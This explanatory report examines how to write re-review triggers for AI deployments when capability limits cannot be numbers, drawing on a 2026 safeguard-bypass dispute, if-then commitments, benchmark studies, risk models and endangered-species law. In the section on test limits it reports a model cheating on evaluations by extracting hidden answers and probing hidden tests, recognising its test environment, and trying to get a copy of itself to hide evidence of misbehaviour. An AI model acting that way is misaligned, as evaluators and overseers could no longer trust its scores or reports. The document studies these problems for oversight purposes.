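# Setting re-review triggers for AI deployment when capability limits cannot be numbers

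## What is a re-review trigger?

A re-review trigger is a condition, fixed in advance, that when met requires someone to reassess, restrict or stop an approved activity. Some writers on AI call it a "tripwire". AI systems need triggers because an approval rests on tests of one model at one moment, with whatever tools and prompting methods the testers had. Afterwards the developer updates the model, customers connect it to new software, and users find ways of prompting it that no tester thought of. The assessment may then no longer describe the system in use, and someone has to decide whether the approval still holds.

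In June 2026 the US government and the AI developer Anthropic disagreed about that question. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. It shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws and was available only to a small number of trusted partners. Fable 5 had extra safeguards to stop the public from using those skills. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private organisations spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards before release, and none of them found a universal jailbreak, meaning a technique that unlocks a wide range of the blocked abilities.

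Three days after the release, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that Anthropic understood the department had acted because officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Fable 5 became available again on 1 July.

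Anthropic did not deny that the bypass worked, but argued that it was not serious enough to justify the government's order. The company said that the technique was narrow, that weaker models could find the same flaws, and that recalling models on such grounds would halt nearly every new release in the industry. Kahn quotes a security researcher, Peter Girnus, who thought that a company that markets its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it. Anthropic later complained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that governments have "no agreed-upon standard for when to act" on a jailbreak. The company had strong commercial reasons to call the order arbitrary. Still, as far as the published accounts show, neither side could point to a condition written down before 9 June that established whether a bypass like this one was serious enough to act on.

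### The six parts

A trigger that could have settled the argument needs six parts, and a short invented example has room for all of them. Suppose a firm wants to use an AI agent to repair its customers' websites. The assessors approve it because, in their tests, the agent could spot known flaws in software but could not break into a network without an expert's guidance. They attach this clause to the approval:

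> Every month, and within two days of any model update or new tool, the security team will run the agent against a practice network. If in any run the agent gets from outside the network to the administrator's account without human hints, the head of security, who does not report to the product team, will declare the trigger met. The firm will then cut the agent off from customers' systems within 24 hours and complete a new assessment before reconnecting it.

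The parts are:

1. the thing observed: the agent's behaviour on a practice network;
2. the level or event that counts: one complete break-in without help;
3. the monitoring: a monthly run, plus another after each update or new tool;
4. the person who decides: the head of security;
5. the consequence: loss of access to customers' systems, and a new assessment;
6. the deadline: 24 hours for the cut-off, with the assessment finished before access returns.

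A re-review clause can fail even when everyone obeys it if it lacks monitoring, a deadline, or a named person to decide. Without monitoring, the agent may cross the line and nobody will know. Without a deadline, the firm can open a review and never close it. Without a named person to decide, the security and product teams will argue over whether a break-in that needed three attempts counts as a break-in.

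The government's action in June had an observation, a body that decided, a consequence and a deadline, since the order took effect at once, but it had no set level. The observation was a report by researchers at Amazon, who had prompted Fable 5 into identifying software vulnerabilities and, in one case, into writing code that showed how to exploit one. Anthropic has since begun drafting a level with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores a jailbreak on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attacker needs to use it, and how easily someone could come across it. For the most severe class, Anthropic promises to start deploying countermeasures immediately "upon confirmation of severity". It has not said who confirms the severity, so the outline published in June still doesn't name a body that decides.

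### What a trigger sets off

A trigger can lead to a new assessment, a restriction or a halt to the activity. A new assessment reconsiders whether the approval still holds, and the activity may continue in the meantime. A restriction lets the activity continue for fewer people, with fewer tools or for fewer purposes.

In practice these overlap, and the Fable 5 episode included all of them. The Commerce Department ordered a restriction on foreign nationals. It became a halt because Anthropic had no way to apply it more narrowly, so anyone drafting a restriction has good reason to check beforehand that the operator can carry it out. A new assessment followed, in which Anthropic, the government and Amazon reviewed the report, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body inside the Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards. The trade publication CyberScoop reported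 that the models returned under an agreement with the department that included new guardrails. In effect, this was another restriction. Anthropic says its new filter blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless coding requests.

OpenAI, another developer, has gone through similar sequences internally. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused limited internal use of a model after failures that its pre-deployment tests had missed, then built new tests and restored limited access. OpenAI tightened its internal controls again in August 2026. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, also from OpenAI, gives two reasons, a security incident involving the company Hugging Face and preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, "may" meet OpenAI's highest threshold for cyber capability.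 According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, OpenAI let some workloads resume after assessing them individually, while a significant number stayed paused until it could move them to more secure environments.

The amount of evidence a trigger should require depends partly on its consequence. A firm can reasonably repeat an assessment on a weak signal, even if it finds nothing. Withdrawing a product from hundreds of millions of people on the same signal is much harder to defend, which was the core of Anthropic's objection.

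### Numeric limits, non-numeric limits and surrogates

The second part of a trigger, the level that counts, causes most of the difficulty. A numeric limit states that level as a count or measured value of the harm or the capability itself. Karnofsky (2024) gives an example in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank. His tripwire is a model that can advise a malicious person well enough to give that person a "substantial chance" of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. He suggests in a note that "substantial" might mean greater than 10 percent.

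Without the note, the same tripwire is a non-numeric limit. It describes what the model can do for someone, and a reader has to judge whether a given model fits the description. A non-numeric limit can also be a comparison (the model helps more than existing tools do) or an event, like the unaided break-in in the invented clause.

A surrogate is something observable that stands in for a harm or capability that nobody can practically count. The best-known AI example is training compute, the amount of computation used to make a model. Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a brief from an industry body, explains that compute is used because it is fairly easy to measure and models trained with more of it have so far tended to be more capable. But a small, efficient model can be dangerous and still fall below a compute limit, while large models with only harmless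 abilities exceed it and take up evaluators' time. The Forum would use compute at best as a first filter.

Compute is a number, but it doesn't measure how much a model would help someone build a weapon. A compute limit is therefore still a non-numeric limit on that capability, and so is a limit on test scores. A safety policy can include many figures without setting a numeric limit on what it is meant to prevent.

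Surrogates also differ in how closely they track what they stand for. Karnofsky describes the common practice of giving a model chemistry and biology questions that are strictly easier than advising on a weapon. If the model does worse than a person working without an advanced language model, it would probably make a poor substitute for an expert adviser. A good score is much less conclusive, because a model can answer exam questions without being able to guide a novice through months of laboratory work. In a follow-up, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) proposed pairing tripwires with "limit evals", the hardest relevant tests that anyone could in principle run. One would have the model guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. This would measure the capability much more directly, but it would be slow and expensive, and a developer could hardly repeat it after every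 update.

### If-then commitments

Karnofsky's tripwire is part of a wider scheme called the if-then commitment, the closest thing AI policy has to an established form of trigger. The developer promises that if a model has capability X, safeguards Y will be in place, and that it will delay deployment or development if it needs the time. In Karnofsky's worked example, X is the ability to advise on a weapon. Y requires that the developer deploy the model only if a determined person would reliably fail to get such advice from it, and store the model's weights (the learned parameters needed to run it) only if terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. Because most tests are easier than the real task, Karnofsky also allows for a buffer, so that the developer acts when tests suggest the capability is near.

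The framework is appealing partly because people who disagree about the future can sign the same commitment. Those who expect the capability soon can expect safeguards soon, while those who think it will never arrive have agreed to little more than testing. Karnofsky discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic and has financial exposure to Anthropic and OpenAI through his spouse, which is relevant because the framework he recommends began as company policy. He thinks that voluntary commitments alone will probably not keep risks low, that testers may never be able to rule out a tripwire capability completely, and that the framework suits sudden catastrophes better than harms that build up over many small incidents.

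An if-then commitment covers two of the six parts well, the level and the consequence, and covers the others less fully. Karnofsky treats enforcement as a separate question, and in 2024 his answer relied on company boards, outside auditors, most of whom did not yet exist, and future regulation. The scheme also concentrates on preparing safeguards before a model is released, but the "if" condition can be met after release. Karnofsky warns that a model that seemed to lack a capability in testing might show it with different prompts, further training or more tools. Someone therefore has to keep checking the condition after approval, and a re-review trigger specifies who checks, how and how often.

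Companies adopted the idea quickly. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had worked on it with Karnofsky and introduced it in 2023. The first developer piloted such a policy that September, and sixteen companies agreed to publish their own at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published these safety frameworks by December 2025, and nine of the frameworks included capability thresholds. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to write, publish and comply with one.

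The condition for a re-review should be set before the evidence arrives. A developer that sets the level after seeing the evidence, with a finished product waiting, has a strong incentive to set it a little higher than the evidence reaches. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a forum essay, points out that someone drafting a commitment in 2020 might have chosen apparently deceptive behaviour by an AI as a reason to pause. Models have since shown such behaviour, and development continued. The essay concludes that developers should act as though they had signed in 2020. It chooses its condition in hindsight, and nobody knows what a developer would have agreed to at the time, which weakens that conclusion but not the case for setting conditions in advance.

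### Why look at endangered-species law?

AI developers have been writing such conditions for only a few years. United States wildlife agencies have done so since the 1980s. The law requires them to state a limit that reopens review, often for harms that cannot be counted.

The rules are in eCFR's *Consultation Procedures*, part of the online edition of US federal regulations. A federal agency whose project is likely to harm a protected species must first consult a wildlife agency. If the wildlife agency concludes that the project and the harm it causes are lawful, it issues an incidental take statement, which permits unintended harm ("take") up to a specified "amount or extent". The federal agency or the permit applicant must report on the project's progress and its effect on the species. If the harm exceeds the limit, the agency responsible for the project must "immediately" request a new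 review, known as reinitiation of consultation. These rules contain nearly all of the six parts. The part about who decides fits least well, because the agency responsible for the project must itself request the new review.

Nobody finds every fish that a dredger kills, and the regulations have allowed for this from early on. NOAA, the US agency in charge of protected marine species, noted in a 2015 revision that the preamble to the 1986 rules had discussed stating the limit as either a precise number of individuals or a description of the area of land or sea affected. The 2015 text goes further and lets the wildlife agency use a surrogate, such as habitat, under certain conditions.

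Two differences limit what AI oversight can borrow from wildlife regulation. A biologist can recognize a dead fish and lacks only the count, but an AI evaluator may not know whether a model has a capability at all until someone finds the right prompt. Also, the wildlife agency sets the limit for a project it does not run, while under California's law the AI developer still defines its own limit.

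## Why can a limit on AI capability often not be set as a number?

People who ask for a numeric limit on AI may mean different quantities. A capability number measures what a model can do, such as the share of test tasks it completes. A risk number measures the harm expected from the model, usually as the probability of a harmful event multiplied by its severity. An input number measures what went into making the model, usually training compute.

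A capability number can serve as a limit if different testers get roughly the same score, if the test can register scores above the limit, and if someone has shown that danger begins somewhere near the limit. Setting a risk number requires estimating how many people would misuse the model, how often they would succeed and how much damage they would do. California's Senate Bill 53 defines catastrophic risk with numbers for severity but only words for probability. xAI, the company behind the Grok models, reproduces the definition in its safety framework, the *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025). It is a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage.

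A numerical limit on an input works only if the input has a stable relation to the danger. Training compute may work as a first filter, but it is much less useful for deciding when to reopen an approval. It stays the same after release unless the developer trains the model further, so a trigger based on it would not fire when customers attach new tools to the model or learn to do new things with it.

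Most proposals for numeric limits therefore rely on capability numbers, and these have run into four difficulties.

### The same model can get very different scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so players must work out both the rules and the aim. People can solve all of them. The games don't test a dangerous skill, but ARC Prize, which runs them, has published unusually full figures on how much the test set-up affects scores. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for OpenAI's newest flagship model with two harnesses. A harness is the software that passes information to the model and carries out its moves. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI-designed features that preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compress long histories.

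Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, and ARC Prize published both on the same day. The score also depended on how much reasoning the testers allowed. With the Standard harness, it ranged from 17.5% on the "low" setting to 62.7% on the maximum, though the model did better with no extra reasoning (35.2%) than on "low". With the Provider Adapter, the model scored 96.7% even with reasoning set to "none".

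If a regulator had set a limit of 80% on this test, Astra would have scored above it with one harness and below it with the other on the same day, and neither score would have been a mistake. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare developers under equal conditions, and the Provider Adapter to find out what a model can do with its own maker's tools. For a safety limit, what the model can do with good tools matters more, because users will have them. But someone may build a better harness next month. In July, OpenAI tripled the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, by changing two settings, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). A score therefore shows only that a model can do at least that well.

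A drafter can make the number repeatable by writing the harness and settings into the limit, but this ties the limit to a set-up that users may soon abandon. Leaving out the harness and settings is worse, as press coverage of Astra showed. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news outlets, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses.

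### The test can run out of hard tasks

A numerical limit is useless if the test can't measure that high. METR expresses a model's ability as a time horizon, the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. A task's length is the estimated time a skilled person would need to do it. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it got three estimates of the model's time horizon.

The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. In others it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with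 a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

Part of the difficulty is deciding how to score attempts that involve cheating. METR could set a rule in advance, but any rule has a drawback. If a model finds its way into hidden files, marking the attempt as a failure hides a skill that might worry a security team, while marking it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. The other part is a shortage of long tasks. Once METR discarded the attempts that involved cheating, it had no data left for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. Adding longer tasks is slow because someone has to establish how long a person would need for each. A score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 presents the same problem, because a stronger model could hardly score higher.

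METR still reached a conclusion, but by judgement rather than measurement. It did not believe that GPT-5.6 Sol met OpenAI's highest threshold for AI self-improvement, based on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion also carries a caveat about independence, because OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post before publication. METR understood this review to be about confidentiality and says it changed no conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

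### A high score may not mean much harm

A test score can serve as a limit only if it corresponds to a real danger, even when the score is repeatable and models are still well below the maximum. Language models already outperform experts on written tests of laboratory biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) examined whether that knowledge helps beginners do laboratory work.

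The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The five tasks ranged from accurate pipetting to producing virus particles, and together they modelled the procedure for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks. The staff who assessed the results didn't know who had used a model.

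Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, the trial's main outcome, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without. They calculated that, with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They then pooled the results of all the tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned before seeing the data. The estimated uplift was 1.42, meaning that people with a language model were that many times as likely to succeed on a typical task. The 95% credible interval, the range with a 95% probability of containing the true value under the statistical model, was 0.74 to 2.62.

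That interval is wide enough that access to a model could cut people's chance of success by about a quarter or more than double it. If a safety framework had set its limit at a twofold uplift, the largest public trial of its kind could not have shown whether the models of mid-2025 exceeded it. Karnofsky's suggested figure of 10% for a "substantial chance" would have been almost as hard to apply, because the group with models was below 10% but would have been above it with four more successes.

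Whether a limit is crossed can also depend on which outcome it measures. People with models succeeded at growing cells more often (68.8% versus 55.3%, a difference just short of statistical significance) and about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the group with models reached the step. A limit on finished work would have given a different answer from a limit on progress or speed.

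Hong and colleagues write that strong test scores may overestimate how much models help in a physical laboratory, but that their own results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case. Their participants had four hours of training in how to use the models, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image for analysis, so better-trained users might have got more out of the same models. Newer models may also offer more help. The trial ended in August 2025, and developers had released stronger models by February 2026, the date of the paper.

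### The model may recognise the test

A low score is also hard to interpret, because a model that can tell a test from ordinary use may behave differently in the test. xAI acknowledged in its 2025 framework that this could happen "intentionally or unintentionally". METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, which reasoned about METR's evaluation environment. OpenAI had also told METR of incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

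METR was somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If later models misbehave much less, METR might become more worried, since they may have learned to avoid detection. It adds that ordinary testing before release can't settle whether they have, because it doesn't give outsiders enough access to the developer's internal systems. Under a numeric limit on bad behaviour, a falling number could therefore mean either that models are behaving better or that they are hiding their misbehaviour better.

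The evidence is thinner for capability limits. METR doesn't report that GPT-5.6 Sol held back, and the model's cheating would, if anything, have raised its score. The concern also applies only when a model fails a test, because it may have been unable to pass or may not have tried. A model that breaks into a practice network has shown that it can, whether or not it knew the network was for practice. So a numeric limit can still identify a dangerous model, but staying under the limit is weak evidence that a model is safe.

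### The case for using probabilities

Researchers who model risk accept most of these criticisms of test scores but conclude that AI needs better numbers. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, reviewed developers' thresholds for cyberattacks and found that nearly all were stated in words. One exception was the company Magic, whose threshold includes at least a tenfold fall in an expert attacker's cost of finding new software flaws. The researchers want quantitative thresholds partly "so that we know when we are approaching them". This is a good argument, because a developer that has promised to act on "meaningful uplift" can't easily tell whether it is a week or a year from reaching that threshold.

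Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, add that if-then commitments never measure the risk itself. A developer may put in the promised safeguards without knowing how far they reduce the danger, or whether they reduce it enough. Their alternative starts with a specific kind of attack and estimates the damage to expect from it in a year:

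> expected damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

They first fill in the formula for a world with little or no AI, using past cases and intelligence on real attackers. Then they ask how each factor would change if attackers had a model with a given score on two public tests of hacking skill. Experts estimate these changes separately, discuss their disagreements and estimate again. Each expert gives a range, so a computer draws thousands of combinations from those ranges to produce a spread of possible totals.

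Suppose 100 groups each make ten attempts a year, succeed 2% of the time and do $1 million of damage per success. The total damage would be $20 million a year. If a model raised the success rate to 3%, the total would be $30 million, and a regulator could compare the extra $10 million with a limit. But an expert who believed that the model would also triple the number of groups would put the total at $90 million. Murray and colleagues found a similar disagreement among their experts, whose estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers varied far more than their estimates of the chance of success. The spread also grew as the test tasks got harder, so the estimates were least certain for the most capable models, where a limit would matter most.

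Jackson and colleagues prefer a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked factors in which new evidence about one updates the probabilities of the others. It can include both defenders' measures and attackers' abilities, and it is meant to estimate the probability that a threat crosses a stated level of harm. A high enough probability could trigger an audit or a pause in deployment.

In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a study that broke reactor accidents down into smaller failures, gave each a probability and combined them. The commission also relies on structured expert judgement. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) cites this as a reason to use expert judgement for AI too, where many of the harms have no past cases to count.

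Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers from their cyberattack models for decisions yet, which would include setting capability limits. In seven of the nine models, current AI increased the estimated damage. Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one of the nine. For the others, the team used language models to simulate experts, and one person checked for implausible answers.

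*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 specialists and describes gaps in AI risk modelling. An insurer can check a flood model against records of floods, but the AI catastrophes that concern the modellers have not happened, so nobody can check the predictions. Most of the risk models treat their factors as independent, although an AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. Using language models as experts to estimate risk is partly circular, because they are the same kind of system as the one being assessed.

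The most serious problem for a re-review trigger is that any project can model only some of the ways people might misuse AI, so many of its totals are lower bounds. A limit needs an upper bound, or at least a cautious estimate, because a model that passes on the attacks that were modeled may still fail on others. Lower bounds are still good enough for comparing safeguards or finding where experts disagree. Murray and colleagues are also right that a verbal threshold doesn't remove the uncertainty. Two experts can agree that a model gives "no meaningful uplift" while one has 5% in mind and the other 50%, and they won't discover the difference until someone asks for a figure.

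### xAI's two numeric limits

xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), published in August, set two numerical conditions for deploying a model. The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions from an internal set on biology and chemistry, and its dishonesty rate on a test called MASK had to be below 1 in 2. The company kept both conditions in the December 2025 version, but its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect on 30 June, contains neither number and doesn't mention MASK. Whether a risk is acceptable now depends on "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence", and the passage on accepting risk gives no reason for the change.

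Little may have been lost, because neither number measured a dangerous capability. The limit on restricted questions was based on how often the model refused. A model with expert knowledge of pathogens would pass if it declined 96 questions in 100, while one with little knowledge would fail if it answered too often, even if its answers were useless. The refusal rate is a reasonable check on a safeguard, but only for the kind of request in the question set. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports that the model complied with no more than 2% of harmful requests in chat, even when testers tried to get around its safeguards. On AgentHarm, a test of harmful tasks for models that act as agents, the rate was 30%. The framework still included the limit of 1 in 20 at the time, but it didn't apply to agents.

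The MASK benchmark compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer when it is pressured to lie. xAI set its limit for loss of control, meaning that people can no longer direct or shut down an AI system, at a model lying half the time on MASK. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* replied that MASK has "almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment". That may be too harsh, since a model that lies to its operators would be harder to control. But nobody has shown that the danger begins at 50%, and it is hard to see why a slightly lower rate would be acceptable.

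The number didn't prevent argument about compliance either. When xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a model for programming, it played down the MASK result, arguing that few people would use the model as a general assistant. A copy of *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* on the forum LessWrong points out that the limit had no exception for programming models. The post adds that xAI did not state whether the model had met the limit on restricted questions.

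### Numbers that nobody has tried to get

A developer may have no number because nobody can practically obtain one, or because nobody has tried. Nobody can measure the yearly probability of an AI-assisted pandemic, because there are no past cases to count and no one could run the experiment. A developer also can't measure what a model will be able to do with tools that don't exist yet.

The uplift of a particular model is a harder case. On a standard power calculation, a trial would need about 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the 6.6% success rate that Hong and colleagues found among participants without models. That is four times the size of their trial, which is expensive but possible. However, if the larger trial also took eight weeks in the laboratory and six months to report, the developer would already have replaced the models it tested by the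 time the results came out. The trial could still help check whether cheaper tests predict anything, and a developer that has never paid for such a trial can't claim that the link between test scores and harm is unknowable.

Other missing numbers would take only days to produce. xAI could have published Grok Code Fast 1's score on xAI's own restricted questions, and it could have set a limit for agents on a test it was already running. US wildlife agencies must explain why stating a count is impractical before they may use a surrogate. If AI developers had to do the same, they could reasonably say that the science is too immature to give the probability of a pandemic, but not that it is too immature to give a refusal rate.

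## What does endangered-species law require when a limit is not a number?

US endangered-species law allows a wildlife agency to limit harm without counting animals if it meets three conditions. The agency must explain how what it will measure instead relates to the harm, explain why counting the animals is impractical, and set a clear standard for when a project has exceeded the limit. These conditions grew out of court cases about cattle and owls.

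### From the ban to a new review

The Endangered Species Act of 1973 bans people from "taking" an endangered animal, which includes killing, wounding, capturing, harassing or harming it. The ban also covers government agencies and their employees. Violators face heavy penalties, including imprisonment, and private citizens can sue to stop them.

A separate part of the Act requires every federal agency to ensure that the projects it runs, funds or permits are unlikely to threaten the survival of a protected species or damage its critical habitat, the areas the government has designated as essential to the species. An agency that manages forests or dams may know little about owls or salmon, so it has to consult one of two wildlife agencies. The Fish and Wildlife Service covers land and freshwater species, and NOAA's National Marine Fisheries Service covers sea life and fish such as salmon that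 migrate between rivers and the sea.

The Ninth Circuit's *Oregon Natural Resources Council v. Allen* (2007), a decision of the federal appeals court for the western states, describes the procedure. In outline:

1. The agency responsible for the project checks whether protected species may be present and whether the project may affect them. If so, it begins a consultation with the wildlife agency.
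2. The wildlife agency writes a biological opinion, which states whether the project is likely to threaten the species' survival or damage its critical habitat. If it is, the wildlife agency must suggest alternatives that would avoid this.
3. If the project passes but will probably still kill or injure some animals, the wildlife agency adds an incidental take statement. This contains the limit on harm, measures to reduce the harm, binding conditions, and instructions for handling any animals taken.
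4. Work begins, and the responsible agency or the permit holder monitors and reports the harm.
5. If the harm exceeds the limit, the responsible agency must immediately reinitiate consultation.

Congress added the incidental take statement in 1982 to remove a contradiction in the Act. A dam might satisfy one part of the Act because it posed no threat to a species as a whole, yet violate the ban by killing a few fish. Since the amendment, such deaths have not counted as violations as long as the project keeps to the terms of its statement. This protection, which lawyers call a safe harbour, ends when the harm exceeds the limit. The agency responsible for the project therefore has a strong reason to stay below the limit, but also a reason not to look closely for deaths. In theory that agency may disregard the wildlife agency's opinion, but the Supreme Court has warned that it would do so "at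 its own peril".

A limit is easy to understand when someone can count the animals. The Ninth Circuit's *Arizona Cattle Growers' Association v. United States Fish and Wildlife* (2001) gives examples from earlier cases. Snowmobilers could take no more than two wolves, the builders of a telescope no more than six red squirrels a year, and a landfill project no more than 52 snakes during construction and two a year after that. Congress wanted numbers like these "where possible", but knew they would not always be possible. The House committee that wrote the 1982 amendment gave the example of a power plant that draws in fish eggs along with river water for cooling. It may be impossible to work out how many of the eggs belong to an endangered species.

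Exceeding the limit is only one reason for a new review. Under section 402.16 of the regulations, the agency must also reinitiate consultation if:

- new information shows that the project may affect a protected species or its critical habitat in a way, or to an extent, that the biological opinion did not consider;
- someone changes the project so that it has an effect the opinion did not consider;
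- the government lists a new species, or designates new critical habitat, that the project may affect.

The section applies only while the federal agency has, or could lawfully exercise, some discretion over the project. Every reason in this list depends on an official's judgment of whether an effect is new, not on a count or a surrogate. An official who expected some harm from the start can easily conclude that an effect isn't new. A limit fixed in advance leaves less to the official's judgment.

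### Ecological conditions that "do not improve"

The ranchers who brought the *Arizona Cattle Growers* case held or wanted permits to graze cattle on federal land in south-eastern Arizona. The Fish and Wildlife Service had attached incidental take statements to the grazing programmes, and the ranchers objected to a vague limit in them because they had to comply with it.

Most of the disputed statements failed because the Service had no good evidence that the protected animals lived where the cattle grazed. On one piece of land, it relied on the possibility that two-inch Gila topminnows would travel up 1,000 feet of dry streambed and over waterfalls up to three feet high. Another statement covered the razorback sucker, a fish nobody had reported in the area since 1991. The Service would have treated the limit as exceeded if the land deteriorated and nobody could rule out grazing as a cause.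 The judges did not have to decide whether that wording was acceptable. They refused to make the ranchers prove that the fish was absent, because that would have meant proving a negative.

On the 22,592-acre Cow Flat allotment along the Blue River, by contrast, surveys had found a small protected fish, the loach minnow, three years running. Cattle crossing the river could trample the minnows and their eggs, and soil loosened by grazing could fill the gaps between stones where the fish rest and spawn. The court agreed that grazing would harm them. The Service expected the deaths to be "difficult to detect", so it used the state of the land as a surrogate for the number of deaths. The ranchers would exceed the limit if "[e]cological conditions do not improve under the proposed livestock management". Improvement could show in the watershed, soil, vegetation, river banks or stream channel, and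 the Service listed features of these ranging from plant litter to water temperature.

This condition set no amount of improvement, no deadline, and no way to weigh one change against another. Suppose that after two years the grass is thicker and more native plants have returned, but the stream is warmer and part of a bank has collapsed. A rancher reading the condition could not tell whether things had improved.

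The Ninth Circuit struck the condition down because it left compliance to the "unfettered discretion" of the Service, so neither the ranchers nor the US Forest Service, which managed the land, could judge whether they were complying. The condition also made them responsible for the general improvement of some 22,000 acres, and the Service had not explained how a failure to improve the land would kill minnows. The government replied that the statement provided for studies that would supply the missing measurements, but this did not persuade the court. It is a weak defence of any limit, since people who have to comply now cannot use details that will be worked out later.

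The judges wrote that they had "never held that a numerical limit is required", and they accepted that ecological conditions could serve as a surrogate if the Service linked them to the harm. The Service didn't have to predict how many minnows would die to establish that link, but it did have to show that it couldn't practically obtain a number.

### "All spotted owls"

The limit in *Allen* had the opposite fault. Anyone could understand it, but nobody could exceed it by carrying out the project as planned.

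In 2001 the Forest Service and the Bureau of Land Management wanted to hold about 75 timber sales on 64,006 acres of federal land, mostly in the Rogue River basin in Oregon. The northern spotted owl, a threatened species, lives in these forests. The Fish and Wildlife Service found that the logging would remove 22,227 acres of forest suitable for nesting, roosting or feeding, but was not likely to threaten the owl's survival. Its incidental take statement permitted the take of "all spotted owls" affected when loggers cleared or degraded those 22,227 acres, without giving a number of owls. Conservation groups sued.

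During the case, the court ruled in another dispute that the Service had been using too lenient a test for damage to critical habitat. The Service therefore withdrew its approval for logging on 5,383 acres of the owl's critical habitat and started a new review of that part, but left the incidental take statement unchanged. The Ninth Circuit held that the statement could not remain valid on its own, because it permitted harm to owls from logging that the Service no longer approved. An incidental take statement depends on the assessment behind it, so a wildlife agency that withdraws a material part of that assessment must also reconsider the permission.

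The Service also gave no number of owls. It argued that it had quantified the harm in acres of habitat, but the judges replied that acres were not the kind of number Congress had in mind. The Service could still use acres as a surrogate if it explained why it couldn't give a number of owls, but it hadn't. In an appendix to its opinion, the Service said only that the survey data were "out-of-date" and that surveys "have been discontinued or reduced". It never claimed that new surveys were impossible, and the court held that failing to do them did not make a number impractical. The judges cited a 2006 decision against an agency that had given no number of desert tortoises because it had not estimated how many lived in the area.

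The most important holding for re-review triggers concerned the words "all spotted owls". Suppose the biologists had expected the logging to harm 30 owls, and the loggers had already harmed 30 after cutting a quarter of the forest. With a limit of 30, harming one more would reopen the review. Under the actual statement, which allowed harm to "all" the owls, the loggers could continue through the other three-quarters. They would reach the limit only by finishing the project, too late for a review to stop any of the logging. In the court's words, the permitted harm was "coextensive with the project's own scope". New information about the owls would have remained a separate ground for review, but without an expected number, an official would have had little to compare it with.

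The Service argued that an incidental take statement doesn't need to trigger a new consultation, because its purpose is to lift the ban on take. The judges answered that this would make the rules on monitoring and reinitiation meaningless. They also cited the 1982 committee report, in which the committee expected agencies to reinitiate consultation immediately if the harm exceeded the specified level. They added that the Service could use habitat as a surrogate for a numerical limit, but that no limit could be "so indeterminate" that it no longer worked as a trigger.

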